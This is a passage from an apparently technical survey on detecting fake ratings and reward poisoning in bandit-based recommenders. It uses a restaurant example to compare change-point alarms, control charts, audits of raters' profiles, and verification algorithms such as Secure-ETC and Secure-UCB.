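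The alarms came early because the attack was crude. It used rewards with no lower limit to reduce an arm's average by a large amount at once. An attacker who injects fake ratings can use only valid values and has to move an established arm's average gradually. The simulations therefore provide no detection rate for injection.

The paper also tested an attack designed to avoid the alarm. The attack succeeded when r exceeded μ by 0.8β(1), with selections of the target growing in proportion to the number of rounds, but failed when the excess was 1.2β(1). Both results match the theory.

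### How an attack stays hidden

An attack escapes the test as long as every pair of running averages for an arm differs by less than the sum of their margins. How far the attack can move the average undetected depends mainly on how many clean records the arm had before the first fake one. With 346 clean records, the average can eventually fall by about 0.16 without an alarm, and with 10,000 it can fall by only 0.035.

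A restaurant with few records has little protection. Suppose the newcomer had only 20 genuine records, averaging 0.7, when the attack began at round 20,000. Solving the UCB index directly shows that about 150 zeros would keep it hidden until round one million, but it would take about 650 to trigger the alarm. The test therefore works best for established items, although new items most need a fair trial and are the easiest to suppress.

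Tampering is easier to detect when rewards have little noise. With σ = 0.05, as in the Thompson sampling test by Zeng and colleagues, two zeros after ten ratings averaging 0.9 would set off the alarm. However, the platform would have to know that the noise was this low.

Fake rewards that are present from the first record can go completely undetected, because the test only compares an arm with its own past. The stealthy attack of Wang and colleagues relies on this. The attacker subtracts the same amount from every reward, starting with the first, on every competitor except the first arm. All the running averages fall by that amount, so the differences between them don't change, and the alarm is no more likely than on an arm that hasn't been tampered with.

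An injector can't subtract from genuine ratings, but can get a similar effect by adding fake ones at a steady rate. Suppose a restaurant's honest ratings average 0.7, and from opening day a rival posts one zero for each of them. The overall average will hold steady near 0.35, and the test will give the same result as it would for a mediocre restaurant that has never changed.

If all the fakes arrive before the honest ratings, the alarm may eventually go off, but misleadingly, because the change it detects is the arrival of honest ratings. For example, if a new restaurant receives 100 zeros before its first customer, the intervals no longer share a point once 188 honest ratings averaging 0.7 have followed. A platform that distrusted the newer records would then delete the honest ones. A bandit might not even collect those 188 ratings, since UCB would rank the restaurant below its rival and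 stop showing it.

### When quality really falls

The guarantee that false alarms have a total probability of at most δ holds only for arms that do not change. Suppose the cook leaves after 346 records and the restaurant's true mean drops from 0.7 to 0.4. Honest ratings then lower the average, and after about 1,400 of them the upper end of the interval falls below 0.538, which triggers the alarm even though every record is genuine. The figure of 1,400 is also calculated from the formula, assuming that the ratings follow their expected average.

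The test correctly detects that the arm has changed, but wrongly reports an attack. No choice of δ can fix this, because a smaller δ only widens the margins and delays the alarm, and a large enough change will always trigger it eventually. On a platform where restaurants change hands, films age and adverts lose their appeal, most alarms could come from honest feedback.

The size of the change is some evidence of its cause. Zeros set off the alarm after 245 records, while a real decline to 0.4 takes nearly six times as many. A decline to 0.55 would probably never set it off, because it is still above the old lower end. But a restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning may also get almost all zeros, and an attacker can mix higher scores into the fakes to imitate an ordinary decline.

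Popular arms get many false alarms of this kind because their margins are narrow, and those alarms come late. If the established restaurant's ratings drop from an average of 0.5 to 0.4 after the first 10,000, the old ratings keep its overall average up, and the alarm goes off only after about 14,200 new ratings.

### Detectors built for changing arms

Research on bandits whose arms really do change uses the same kind of alarm for another purpose. In a piecewise-stationary bandit, each arm's mean is constant for a while and then jumps at an unknown time. Change-point detectors look for the jump so that the algorithm can stop relying on outdated feedback. *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. Signalling in every round eliminates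 delay but makes the detector useless, while a detector that never signals avoids false alarms but misses every change.

Their detector also checks whether intervals still share a point, using a rule from Shekhar and Ramdas's *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023). The rule starts a new series of intervals at every record, each computed only from that record onwards. A series that begins just after a change contains none of the old ratings, so they don't raise its average. The rule needs only series that run forwards in time. Shekhar and Ramdas's earlier version, in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), compared one forward series with others running backwards, which in practice usually required independent records.

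The guarantee is instead that, for a chosen α, the average number of records before a false alarm is at least 1/α. With α at one in a million and margins of the same form as before, the alarm on the restaurant with 346 records would go off after 45 zeros in a row instead of 245. The established restaurant's fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would take about 4,600 ratings to detect instead of 14,200. For the newcomer's honest fall from 0.7 to 0.4, the gain is negligible, with detection after about 1,370 ratings instead of 1,400. These figures are again calculations, and the tighter intervals that Shekhar and Ramdas use could shorten the delays.

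These detectors also need enough data from before the change. Genalti and colleagues' guarantee requires at least 68 · log(T²) records when the rewards have finite variance, or about 1,880 for a million rounds. The newcomer has only 346. The method is meant for finance and telecommunications, where rewards can take extreme values, so the requirement may be stricter than star ratings need. In *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) propose two tests for when the platform does not know the reward distribution before or after the change. They prove that the detection delay grows with the horizon at the best possible rate.

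A detector cannot detect a change in an arm that the bandit no longer shows. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) therefore shows every arm at regular intervals, whatever its average reward. If a platform with ten arms reserves 5% of its rounds for this, each arm gets one forced showing every 200 rounds, or 5,000 in a million. The restaurant that received 100 zeros before opening would then collect its 188 honest ratings within about 38,000 rounds. However, the platform would often show arms with lower estimated rewards. *DAL* (2025), which adds a change detector to an existing bandit algorithm, counts this forced exploration and the detector's delay as separate sources of regret.

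Ratings may also violate the assumption of independence. A short-staffed weekend can produce twenty poor ratings in a row without any lasting change in the restaurant. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) covers arms whose rewards depend on a hidden state that varies over time. Its detector compares the first half of a window of records with the second half. The alarm threshold has one part for random noise and another for swings in the hidden state. The second part must be largest when the records are close together in time. Without it, the detector could raise a false alarm after a bad weekend.

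Slow drift is also difficult to handle because the arm doesn't change at a single moment. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) warns against intersecting intervals when the true mean moves, because the intersection may be empty. An empty intersection is a failure when estimating the mean, but Wang and colleagues use it as their alarm. Their test therefore treats gradual ageing as evidence of tampering, just as it does a sudden fall.

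Limited experimental evidence suggests that change detection can help a misled UCB learner abandon a bad option sooner. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) simulates a player who first makes one option attractive to a UCB learner and then lowers its reward. No records are fake, and the case resembles a seller who earns a good reputation and then cuts quality. After 1,000 good rewards, plain UCB stayed with the option for another 3,526 rounds, but a version that reset itself after a drop in reward stayed for only three. This was a single constructed case without noise, in which any drop is obvious, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a learner would react to real ratings.

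### What to do after an alarm

Wang and colleagues treat the response to an alarm as outside the paper's scope, although they mention restarting the estimate of the arm's reward as one possibility. In their simulations, they stop counting selections of the target once the alarm sounds. Their count therefore measures how long an attack lasts before it is noticed, but not whether the platform recovers.

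If the restaurant has really changed, the old records are misleading and the platform should rely on the new ones. If the new records come from an attack, it should rely on the old ones. A platform that mistakes an attack for a real change and keeps only the 245 zeros lets the attack succeed. If it instead assumes an attack and keeps only the 346 old records, it may go on recommending a restaurant that has become worse.

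Deleting both sets avoids that choice. UCB then gives the restaurant a large bonus for uncertainty, shows it again and collects new ratings. But the restaurant has lost the clean records that made the test effective, so it is now as exposed as a new one. An attacker who can pay for 245 zeros can force this reset, then attack the restaurant again while it has few records. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* points out that resetting can also turn a very precise estimate into an almost worthless one in a single step.

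After an alarm signals a change, *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) computes a set of possible starting points that the data do not rule out. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid here, because the timing of the alarm depends on the data. Investigators could then focus on the records around and after the likely starting point, and check whether they came from paying customers. The ratings alone cannot show whether those customers were real, so the platform needs outside evidence, such as a few ratings that it knows to be genuine.

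## What else can an audit of an item compare?

A test that compares an item only with its own past will miss fakes that arrive from the first day. For example, if a new restaurant gets one fake rating of zero for every honest rating, its average stays near 0.35 instead of 0.7. To detect these fakes, an auditor has to compare the restaurant's ratings with other information, such as the ratings of similar restaurants, the raters' tastes, the kinds of accounts they have, or the platform's log of what it displayed.

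### Similar items

Factories often monitor a production line with a control chart. They measure samples of the product and investigate when a sample's average falls outside limits calculated from earlier output. Bhaumik, Williams and colleagues (2006), in *Securing collaborative filtering against malicious attacks through anomaly detection*, applied the idea to recommenders. The auditor takes a group of similar items, assumes that they are clean, and calculates

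limits = X̄ ± 3S̄ / √(n − 0.5)

X̄ is the average rating across these items, S̄ is the average standard deviation of an item's ratings, and n is the average number of ratings per item. An average rating above the upper limit suggests that an item was promoted, and one below the lower limit suggests that it was suppressed.

In *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams (2006) reports tests on MovieLens films. He grouped the films by number of ratings (25 to 40, 80 to 120, or 200 to 300) and by whether their average rating was below or above 3.0. He set each group's limits using 30 or 50 films and tested them on another 14 to 50. Every fake account gave its target film five stars or one star.

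The limits caught every promoted film in three of the five groups when fake accounts equaled 3% of users, or about 28 accounts. They did poorly against small promotion attacks on well-liked films with at least 80 ratings. The detection rate for one-star attacks of the same size was very high in all groups.

The formula explains the difference. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, the limits for the most heavily rated films are roughly 3.63 and 4.01. Adding 28 five-star ratings to a film with 246 ratings averaging 3.82 raises its average only to 3.94, which is within the limits, but adding 28 one-star ratings lowers it to 3.53, which is below them. A film with 31 ratings averaging 2.61 rises to 3.74 after 28 five-star ratings, far above its upper limit of about 3.15.

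The precision figures are less informative. Williams counted false alarms on the untouched test films and then attacked all of them, so half the cases were attacks. Precision would be far lower on a platform where few items are under attack. Precision rose with attack size because the limits caught more of the attacked films. Williams takes the rise as a sign of fewer false alarms, but the number of false alarms on untouched films cannot depend on the size of an attack.

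False alarms are likely because a control chart assumes that all the products are supposed to be the same, and restaurants differ. Suppose similar restaurants average 0.6, with about 346 records each and a standard deviation of 0.5. The limits are then 0.52 and 0.68. These limits would expose the restaurant that received a zero for every honest rating. In the running example, they would flag the newcomer after 121 zeros, compared with 245 for the test on its own history. But the newcomer was already outside the limits before the attack began, because its honest average was 0.7.

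An auditor can widen the limits to allow for real differences in quality. If the true values of similar restaurants have a standard deviation of 0.1, the limits become 0.29 and 0.91. The newcomer now falls inside them, but so does the restaurant that a rival has held at 0.35 since it opened. Only a larger attack, like the one that lowers the newcomer to 0.13, still triggers an alarm.

Williams also describes limits based on a 95% confidence interval, X̄ ± 1.96σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the item averages and k is the number of items. He expects 95% of clean items to fall inside these limits, but the interval measures uncertainty about the group's overall average, not the spread of individual items. With 50 items and normally distributed averages, about 78% of clean items would fall outside it. This probably explains why he found that these limits had much lower precision than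 the factory limits.

The comparison group must also be free of fake feedback. An attacker might push all nine competitors down to 0.13. If the auditor then calculates the limits from current ratings, the ten restaurants average 0.17, and the target, at 0.5, appears to be the anomaly.

### The item's learned representation

Many recommenders store more about an item than its average rating. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector, and predicts a user's rating of an item by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding the results. It fits the vectors so that the predictions match the known ratings as closely as possible.

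An item's vector therefore describes which users like it, and an auditor can check how far a batch of new ratings moves it. If the user vectors stay fixed and the system fits the item's vector by least squares, the shift is

v′ − v = M⁻¹ Σ (r − u·v) u

v and v′ are the item's vectors before and after the batch. The sum runs over the new ratings, r is a rating, u is the rater's vector, and u·v is the rating the system predicted. M is a matrix that grows as the item collects ratings, so the vector of an item with many ratings moves less. The size of the shift from each rating depends on how wrong the prediction was, and its direction depends on the rater's tastes. Shifts from fake ratings by similar accounts add up, whereas those from honest errors partly cancel.

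Suppose 100 meat-eaters give a restaurant an average of 4.5 stars and 100 vegetarians give it 2.5. Fifty fake accounts with vegetarian histories then give it five stars. The overall average rises from 3.5 to 3.8, while the rating predicted for vegetarians rises from 2.5 to 3.3, almost three times as much. Auditing the vector would therefore give a much clearer signal than auditing the average. The calculation is idealised, so it doesn't give detection or false alarm rates for real ratings.

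A new vegetarian menu would produce the same shift without any fake ratings. An attacker can also weaken the signal by creating accounts with the same mix of tastes as the restaurant's customers, because an account's vector comes from its other ratings, which the attacker chooses. If all raters had identical vectors, the formula would give only the change in the average.

Retraining can also change the user and item vectors even if no ratings have changed, because rotating them all together leaves every prediction the same. The auditor must therefore hold the user vectors fixed or compare predictions instead. The method also requires a record of who submitted each rating, so it cannot be applied to the history of (arm, reward) pairs in the injection model.

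### The people who rated it

An audit can compare the share of an item's raters who have no friends on the site with the share among genuine raters. Suppose 20% of genuine raters have no friends there. Among 100 raters of one restaurant, chance alone would make that figure vary by about four percentage points, so if 60 have no friends, something has clearly distorted the group. The auditor still can't tell which of the 60 are fake. An account with no friends and one review may belong to an attacker or to an ordinary person who rarely uses the site, and it has too little history to show which. Rejecting every account with no friends would penalise a fifth of genuine raters.

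Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues, in *Strength in Numbers*, built a detector on this principle. For each item, it takes a property of the raters, such as their number of friends, and compares its distribution with an average distribution from items believed to be clean. The difference between the two is

divergence = Σ (P − Q) · log(P / Q)

where P is the share of the item's raters in a given band of the property and Q is the usual share. In the example above, with natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.72. The detector flags an item if its divergence lies above the upper quartile of all items by more than three times the distance between the quartiles. This rule assumes that most items are clean, since widespread tampering would raise the threshold.

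They tested it on San Francisco businesses with more than 100 Yelp reviews, using eight properties, including photos posted and how often other users had marked a person's reviews as useful. They used Yelp's own filter as the ground truth.

| Share of reviews Yelp had filtered | Businesses | Flagged by the detector | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3 | 5.6% |
| Up to 10% | 2,280 | 68 | 3.0% |
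| 10% to 30% | 1,089 | 161 | 14.8% |
| 30% to 50% | 82 | 58 | 70.7% |
| More than 50% | 74 | 72 | 97.3% |

The method detects heavy tampering well but often misses light tampering. In the running example, 1,526 zeros would make up 82% of the newcomer's records, well inside the top band. The 245 zeros that trigger the alarm on its reward history would make up 41%, a share at which the detector misses nearly three in ten businesses.

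The false alarm rate is uncertain. With only 54 clean businesses, a measured rate of 5.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 15%. The same businesses supplied the reference distribution, which probably lowered the measured rate. If Yelp's filter treats inactive accounts as suspicious, as the detector does, some of their agreement comes from that shared assumption.

Honest audiences also differ from one another. If a business's 100 raters were a random sample of all users, their divergence from the user population should in theory be below 0.01. For the property based on reviews marked useful, Viswanath and colleagues found divergences of up to 0.36 for 90% of the unfiltered businesses, and the detector's threshold was 1.2. A restaurant popular with tourists could have an unusual set of reviewers without any fraud.

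Most businesses have too few reviews for this audit. Only 3,579 of the 30,339 in the dataset had more than 100, so the audit left out 88%. It also offers no protection when an attack needs only a handful of fakes, as in the low-noise test by Zeng and colleagues.

An attacker could try to give fake accounts a normal number of friends but cannot backdate them, so Viswanath and colleagues also compare dates, such as when each account joined. On Yelp, comparing dates flagged two heavily filtered businesses, but the other properties had already caught both. Dates helped much more on Twitter, where they looked for users with fake followers. Out of 69,409 users with more than 1,000 followers, the detector flagged 620 based on their followers' own follower counts and 1,129 based on their followers' join dates, with only 49 users in both groups.

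In a manual check of 50 users from each group, 33 of the 50 flagged by join date had a large cluster of followers who had joined within the same day or week, and another 15 looked very suspicious for other reasons. In the other group, 48 of the 50 were popular users who appeared to trade follows with one another. These followers were mostly real people, so an unusual audience can indicate collusion without fake accounts.

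Comparing account dates makes an attack more expensive. Viswanath and colleagues collected prices from only eight sellers and found new Twitter accounts for $0.09 each, four-year-old accounts for $1, and accounts with 200 active followers for $5. At those prices, 1,526 accounts would cost about $140, $1,500 or $7,600, respectively. The attacker would still have to choose a realistic mix of ages and histories.

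A platform's response to a flagged item should depend on who is behind the fake feedback. Viswanath and colleagues suggest removing the item, placing it lower in search results or adding a warning, which makes sense if the business bought the fakes. In a suppression attack, the flagged business is the victim, and ranking it lower would help the attacker.

### Ratings the platform cannot match to a display

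Because an injected record can concern an arm the platform did not display, the model of Zeng and colleagues suggests a simple check, which is an inference from that model and not a defence they tested. In the model, the algorithm receives exactly one genuine record each time it picks an arm. A platform that logs its own displays can therefore calculate

fake records on an arm = all records on the arm − number of times the platform displayed it

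For the newcomer, this gives exactly 1,872 − 346 = 1,526 fakes. If each record also identifies the display that produced it, the platform can discard all the fakes and keep every genuine rating. Taken literally, the model therefore describes a platform that either keeps no log of displays or does not use it.

On a real platform, a strict matching rule would also remove honest unsolicited ratings, which help to dilute fakes. Suppose the newcomer had 500 of these, averaging 0.7, in addition to its 346 matched ratings. Adding 1,526 fake zeros would lower the overall average to 0.25, so the honest ratings would dilute the attack but not stop it. Counting only matched ratings restores the average to 0.7, but the estimate is less accurate because its standard error is 0.027, compared with 0.017 for all 846 honest ratings.

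Discarding unmatched ratings is worthwhile for a restaurant the app often displays, but a restaurant that gets nearly all its customers through word of mouth would lose almost its entire record. A milder rule is to keep unmatched ratings, count them for each arm, and investigate when their share is far above normal for similar arms.

The attacker could respond by opening the app with fake accounts and rating only what it shows. These records would all match, but the attacker could no longer add zeros to a restaurant that UCB has stopped showing. About 320 fake sessions in a row at round 20,000 would still take the newcomer off the screen. However, if only these two restaurants compete for the top place, UCB would show the newcomer again within a few hundred rounds, and honest customers would start rating it.

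To win permanently, the attacker would need a large share of all traffic. Suppose a share s of sessions is fake and always gives the newcomer 0 and the target 1. In the long run, the newcomer averages 0.7(1 − s) and the target averages 0.5(1 − s) + s. The target's average is higher only if s is more than one sixth, or about 167,000 sessions in a million rounds, compared with 1,526 injected records.

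A platform that handles payments could match ratings to purchases or stays instead of displays. This check would still accept ratings from paying customers who found a restaurant on their own, and would make each fake rating cost as much as a meal. It would not stop sellers who refund purchases in return for five-star ratings, as some on Amazon did, because those purchases are real.

### Choosing which items to examine

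Checking flagged items by hand is slow. The three graduate students who examined the Twitter users had experience with suspicious accounts and still needed 15 to 20 minutes for each user. At that speed, the 362 flagged Yelp businesses would take 90 to 120 hours, and the 1,700 flagged Twitter users would take 425 to 570 hours.

Viswanath and colleagues point out that a higher threshold makes better use of the checkers' time but misses more attacks. Using fewer properties can have a similar effect. On Yelp, the number of friends alone flagged 227 businesses, including 71 of the 74 with more than half their reviews filtered. Using all eight properties flagged 135 more businesses, only one of which was among the 74. Requiring two comparisons to agree would be a mistake, because on Twitter that rule would have kept only 49 of the 1,700 flagged users.

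The size of an anomaly is also a poor guide to its harm. For a bandit, the auditor can recalculate an arm's index without the suspicious records and see whether the recommendation changes. Without the 1,526 zeros, the newcomer's index rises from about 0.24 to 0.95, well above the target's 0.55, so the case is urgent. The case is less urgent if the restaurant would stay near the bottom either way.

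The auditor should check arms that UCB has stopped showing before arms still on display, because those on display continue to collect genuine ratings. Among the arms no longer shown, the auditor should start with those that had many records, which are the least likely to recover without help, according to the lemma of Zeng and colleagues. If several competitors disappear at about the same time, it makes sense to investigate them together and check which arm gained as a result.

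Checkers don't have to examine every account that rated an item. Viswanath and colleagues first examined the raters in the part of the distribution that differed most from the usual one, such as those who had joined in the same week. Williams similarly suggests using alarms on items to narrow down which accounts to classify, since examining every account takes a lot of work on a site with far more users than items.

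Checkers should spend part of their time on randomly chosen items that no detector has flagged, because a ranked list contains no information about the attacks it missed. Checking sixty such items would take up to 20 hours. If the checkers could recognise tampering and found none, the platform could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty unflagged items were under attack.

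## How many trusted observations are needed to check the arms?

An audit can show that an item's ratings are unusual, but often can't show whether the cause is an attack, a new chef or an unusual clientele. The platform can find out by using ratings it knows to be genuine. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, calculate how many of these a bandit needs. They study reward poisoning, so a platform should take some care when applying their results to injected reviews.

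### Paying to see the true reward

In this version of reward poisoning, the attacker sees the chosen arm and its reward, and can replace the reward with any value between 0 and 1. In each round, the algorithm can accept the reward the attacker passes on, or request verification and receive the true reward. Rangi and colleagues mention secure channels and audits as sources of verified rewards, but do not describe either for a review site.

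Without verification, an attacker can succeed simply by replacing the reward with 0 whenever the algorithm picks an arm other than the target. An algorithm that learns well on honest data then soon settles on the target, and the number of rewards the attacker has to alter grows only with log T. Verification is meant to bring regret back to its normal level, which also grows with log T when the gaps between the arms are fixed.

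### Secure-ETC

Secure-ETC (explore-then-commit) verifies every reward during exploration and runs a statistical test for the best arm. The test stops when the probability of choosing the wrong arm is at most 1/T. Secure-ETC then shows the chosen arm in every remaining round and ignores all further feedback, so an attacker who falsifies later rewards can't affect its decisions.

A wrong choice adds at most T to the regret, so if its probability is 1/T, it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. The length of the exploration phase has to depend on the data, because arms with close means take longer to tell apart. For each inferior arm, the number of verifications grows as log T / gap², where the gap is the difference between its mean and the best arm's. Each showing of the arm adds the gap to the regret, so the regret from that arm grows as log T / gap.

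Rangi and colleagues leave the choice of test open. A simple test is to show all arms equally often and stop when the best arm's interval, average ± β(n), lies above all the others. With β(n) from Wang and colleagues' alarm and δ = 1/T, two restaurants with true means of 0.7 and 0.5 need about 1,520 verified ratings each, or 3,040 out of a million rounds. Showing the worse one that often adds about 300 to the regret, compared with 200,000 if an attacker kept it at the top throughout. Ten restaurants, nine of them at 0.5, would need about 16,000 verified ratings in total. These figures come from the formula and assume that the averages equal their expected values.

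Halving the gap to 0.1 raises the number of trusted observations needed for two restaurants to about 13,300. Lengthening the horizon from a million rounds to a hundred million raises it by only 16%.

Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, finds the same dependence on the gap for several learners that share information, such as separate recommenders for different cities. If they share raw ratings, one false rating distorts all their estimates. Their regret no longer depends on the amount of corruption once they have about K · log(·) / gap² verified observations in total, where K is the number of arms. In simulations with 20 arms and 10,000 rounds, regret fell sharply once the number of verified observations passed that threshold.

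Secure-ETC also has a serious drawback for honest users. In the two-restaurant example, it ignores the feedback from about 997,000 rounds, even if every rating is genuine. If the winning restaurant gets worse after the algorithm commits, customers' complaints have no effect. The guarantee assumes that the arms do not change, so a real platform would have to repeat the exploration from time to time.

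### Secure-UCB

Exploration in Secure-ETC could, with a small probability, last until the horizon. Rangi and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that decides in each round whether to verify. Secure-UCB picks the arm with the highest

index = verified average + √(400 log T / N)

where N counts only the arm's verified ratings. It pays for verification if

N ≤ 1200 log T / D²

D is a cautious estimate of the gap between the two best arms. To compute it, the algorithm puts an interval of ±√(3 log T / N) around each verified average, then takes the leader's lower end minus the highest upper end among the other arms. While the leader's interval overlaps another, D is zero and the algorithm verifies every reward. Once the leader's interval is above all the others, D rises and the limit falls, until the leader's number of verified rewards exceeds the limit.

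In the published pseudocode, Secure-UCB discards every unverified reward. The first unverified round therefore leaves all the indices unchanged, and the algorithm picks the same arm for the rest of the run, so in effect it also explores and then commits. The accompanying text mentions a rule for using some unverified rewards, but the pseudocode does not include it.

Secure-UCB has the same order of regret and verification as Secure-ETC, but much larger constants. With a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, its limit on verifications is at least 1.66 million, so the algorithm would verify every round. With a gap of 0.2, by a similar calculation, the two restaurants would need about 660,000 verified ratings instead of 3,040. Rangi and colleagues report no simulations that might show how far a platform could safely reduce these constants.

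Other recent work tries to reduce the number of checks by combining them with data that are easier to obtain. The algorithm in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) receives an easily obtained score for every trial and checks the true outcome more often where it estimates that the score is less reliable. It always keeps a minimum probability of checking, and it stops when the lower limit for the leading arm exceeds the upper limits for all the others. The paper studies how to choose a service design, not how to defend against fake reviews.

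### Why fewer than log T checks are not enough

If the attacker replaces every unverified reward with 0, unverified feedback contains no information about which arm is better, so the algorithm can rely only on its verified ratings. After n verified ratings, the chance that they still favor the wrong arm is roughly e^(−n·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples from two distributions can be told apart. A mistake can cause a loss proportional to T, so n has to reach about log T / KL before the expected loss is small.

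Rangi and colleagues prove a version of this for any algorithm that learns well on honest data. If the number of verifications is of smaller order than log T, for example (log T)^0.9, some attack makes regret grow faster than log T. For restaurants at 0.7 and 0.5, log T / KL is roughly 160, compared with the 3,040 verified ratings in the example above. Both numbers grow with log T, so the method is optimal by the theory's standard, although a better test might need far fewer ratings.

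### A fixed budget for verification

Secure-ETC and Secure-UCB verify as often as the gaps require. A platform may instead have a budget of B verifications for the whole run. Rangi and colleagues prove that if the attacker can alter any number of rewards, there are cases in which the regret is at least of order

T√(K / B)

The normal worst-case regret is of order √(KT), so full recovery is impossible unless B grows in proportion to T.

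This is consistent with the result that log T verifications are enough, because the two results treat the gap differently. Secure-ETC needs a number of verifications proportional to log T only when the gap is fixed. The proof for a limited budget uses a gap too small to detect with B verifications. With ten arms, a million rounds and B = 10,000, the best arm is better than the others by only 0.008, and the proof gives a regret of at least about 5,000. Secure-ETC would need about 16,000 verifications for a gap of 0.2, but for a gap of 0.008 it would need more than there are rounds.

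If each verification counts as one unit of regret, then regret plus the number of verifications over T rounds is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. For a million rounds, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

Secure-BARBAR covers attackers who are also limited, by a corruption budget C. It extends BARBAR, an algorithm by Gupta, Koren and Talwar that divides the run into epochs and draws arms at random, choosing those with small estimated gaps more often. The attacker is weak, meaning they must decide how to alter each arm's reward before seeing which arm the algorithm draws. Much of the corruption therefore falls on arms the algorithm does not draw and has no effect.

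Secure-BARBAR verifies the first B/K rewards of each arm. In later epochs it averages all the feedback on an arm but keeps the result within

verified average ± ( √(ln(2/p) / 2n) + gap/16 )

n is the number of verified rewards on the arm, p is the allowed probability of error, and the gap is the estimate from the previous epoch. With 1,000 verified rewards per arm and p = 0.05, the first part of the margin is 0.043. Later false rewards can't move the estimate outside these limits, no matter how many there are.

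The remaining error is of order 1/√B, and over T rounds it can cost T/√B. If the corruption budget is small, regret of order C is a better bound. Leaving out logarithms, constants and the number of arms, Secure-BARBAR therefore has a regret of order

min{C, T/√B}

With a million rounds and C = 100,000, T/√B equals C when B = 100, so verification only begins to help when B is above 100. With B = 10,000, the bound falls to 10,000. Because of the square root, the platform has to quadruple its checks to halve the bound.

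The theorem omits the regret from exploration itself, which its proof bounds by B. Including this term brings the total at B = 10,000 to 20,000. In this simplified form, the best budget is about 6,300 checks, with a total of about 18,900. The added term is an overestimate, since some of the verified rounds show the best arm. However, the constants in the proof are so large that at a million rounds the full bound exceeds the number of rounds and is therefore uninformative. The example shows how regret scales with the budget, but a platform should not use it to forecast its own regret.

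It is also optimistic to assume a weak attacker, who can't see the chosen arm, because anyone can open an app and see what it recommends. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar result for attackers who see the chosen arm, but the algorithm must know C in advance, and they leave the case of an unknown C open. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), which is partly motivated by fake ratings, also assumes that C is known when attackers see the arm and its true reward.

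### Checking one suspicious restaurant

Checking for a particular suspected attack is easier than finding the best arm. In the running example, the attack lowers the new restaurant's average from 0.70 to 0.13. Suppose the platform obtains 15 verified results, each a click or no click, and treats six or more clicks as evidence of an attack. This test would be wrong less than 1% of the time, whether the restaurant's true average was 0.13 or 0.70.

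Smaller distortions take many more verified results to detect. Telling an average of 0.65 from one of 0.70 with the same error rates takes about 1,900. However, an attack that shifts an average so little rarely changes which restaurant UCB shows.

Checking each of 10,000 restaurants fifteen times would still take 150,000 verified results. An alarm can narrow the search. The audit in the earlier example flagged about 508 restaurants, and checking only those would take about 7,600 verified results.

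### What counts as a trusted reward?

In the theory, a verified reward is the reward the algorithm would have received without an attack. If the bandit learns from clicks, the verified reward is the true response of the customer who saw the recommendation. A mystery shopper's score for a meal measures something else, so the platform would have to find out how scores relate to clicks before using the scores to correct the click data.

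Confirmed purchases are probably the easiest source of trusted observations for a platform that handles payments, but they would include the purchases that some Amazon sellers refunded in exchange for five-star reviews.

Long-standing accounts are weaker evidence, because an attacker can buy old accounts cheaply or take over an honest user's account. A long record of confirmed purchases is harder to fake than an old joining date, but requiring such a record excludes new customers, whose tastes may differ from regular customers' tastes.

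Paid panels and mystery shoppers give the platform more control, since it chooses the raters and can hide their identities from restaurants, but they are expensive. If a visit cost $20, the 3,040 ratings in the Secure-ETC example would cost about $61,000, while 15 ratings of one suspicious restaurant would cost $300.

An honest panel can still give the wrong average if its mix of people differs from the restaurant's customers. If half of a restaurant's customers are meat-eaters who rate it 4.5 stars and half are vegetarians who rate it 2.5, its true average is 3.5, but a panel with 70% meat-eaters would give it 3.9. A larger panel with the same mix would have the same error. The platform can reweight the answers if it knows the mix of customers at each restaurant. The bias does harm mainly when it differs between restaurants, because a panel that is half a star too harsh everywhere still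 ranks them correctly.

The timing of the checks also matters. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) considers trusted outcomes that distinguish the options only in some situations, which are not known in advance. The paper is about choosing configurations of AI systems, but the same difficulty arises with a restaurant that is poor only on busy evenings. Suppose there are ten kinds of visit, and the restaurants differ in only one of them. The learner has to spread its checks over all ten, and the number of checks in Wu's guarantee is about ten times what it would be if the informative kind were known. If that kind of visit is rare, the learner must also wait for it, and regret accumulates in the meantime.

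### When verification makes mistakes

Random errors in verification increase the number of checks needed. If a check reports the opposite of the true click 10% of the time, arms with true averages of 0.7 and 0.5 appear to average 0.66 and 0.5. The gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16, so the platform needs about 56% more checks to tell the arms apart.

Errors that favour the attacker are more dangerous. Suppose the same share of each restaurant's verified ratings is fake, and the fakes give the newcomer a 0 and the target a 1. As with fake sessions, the target has the higher average once that share exceeds one sixth. Secure-ETC would then commit to the wrong restaurant, and more checks of the same kind would make that mistake more likely.

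Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, allow for imperfect audits. Their algorithm receives scores from several raters, who may be honest about some subjects and dishonest about others, and uses occasional audits to learn when to trust each one. The audits only have to be right more often than chance, but the number needed grows as 1/γ², where γ is the amount by which their accuracy exceeds one half. Audits that are right 75% of the time require four times as many as perfect audits would, and those that are right 60% of the time require 25 times as many.

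In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, only two of ten raters were always honest. Performance improved steeply as the share of audited rounds rose to about 5%, then levelled off. On a platform with a million rounds, 5% would be 50,000 audits. The data were synthetic, and Ghasemi and Crowley exclude attackers who corrupt the audits.

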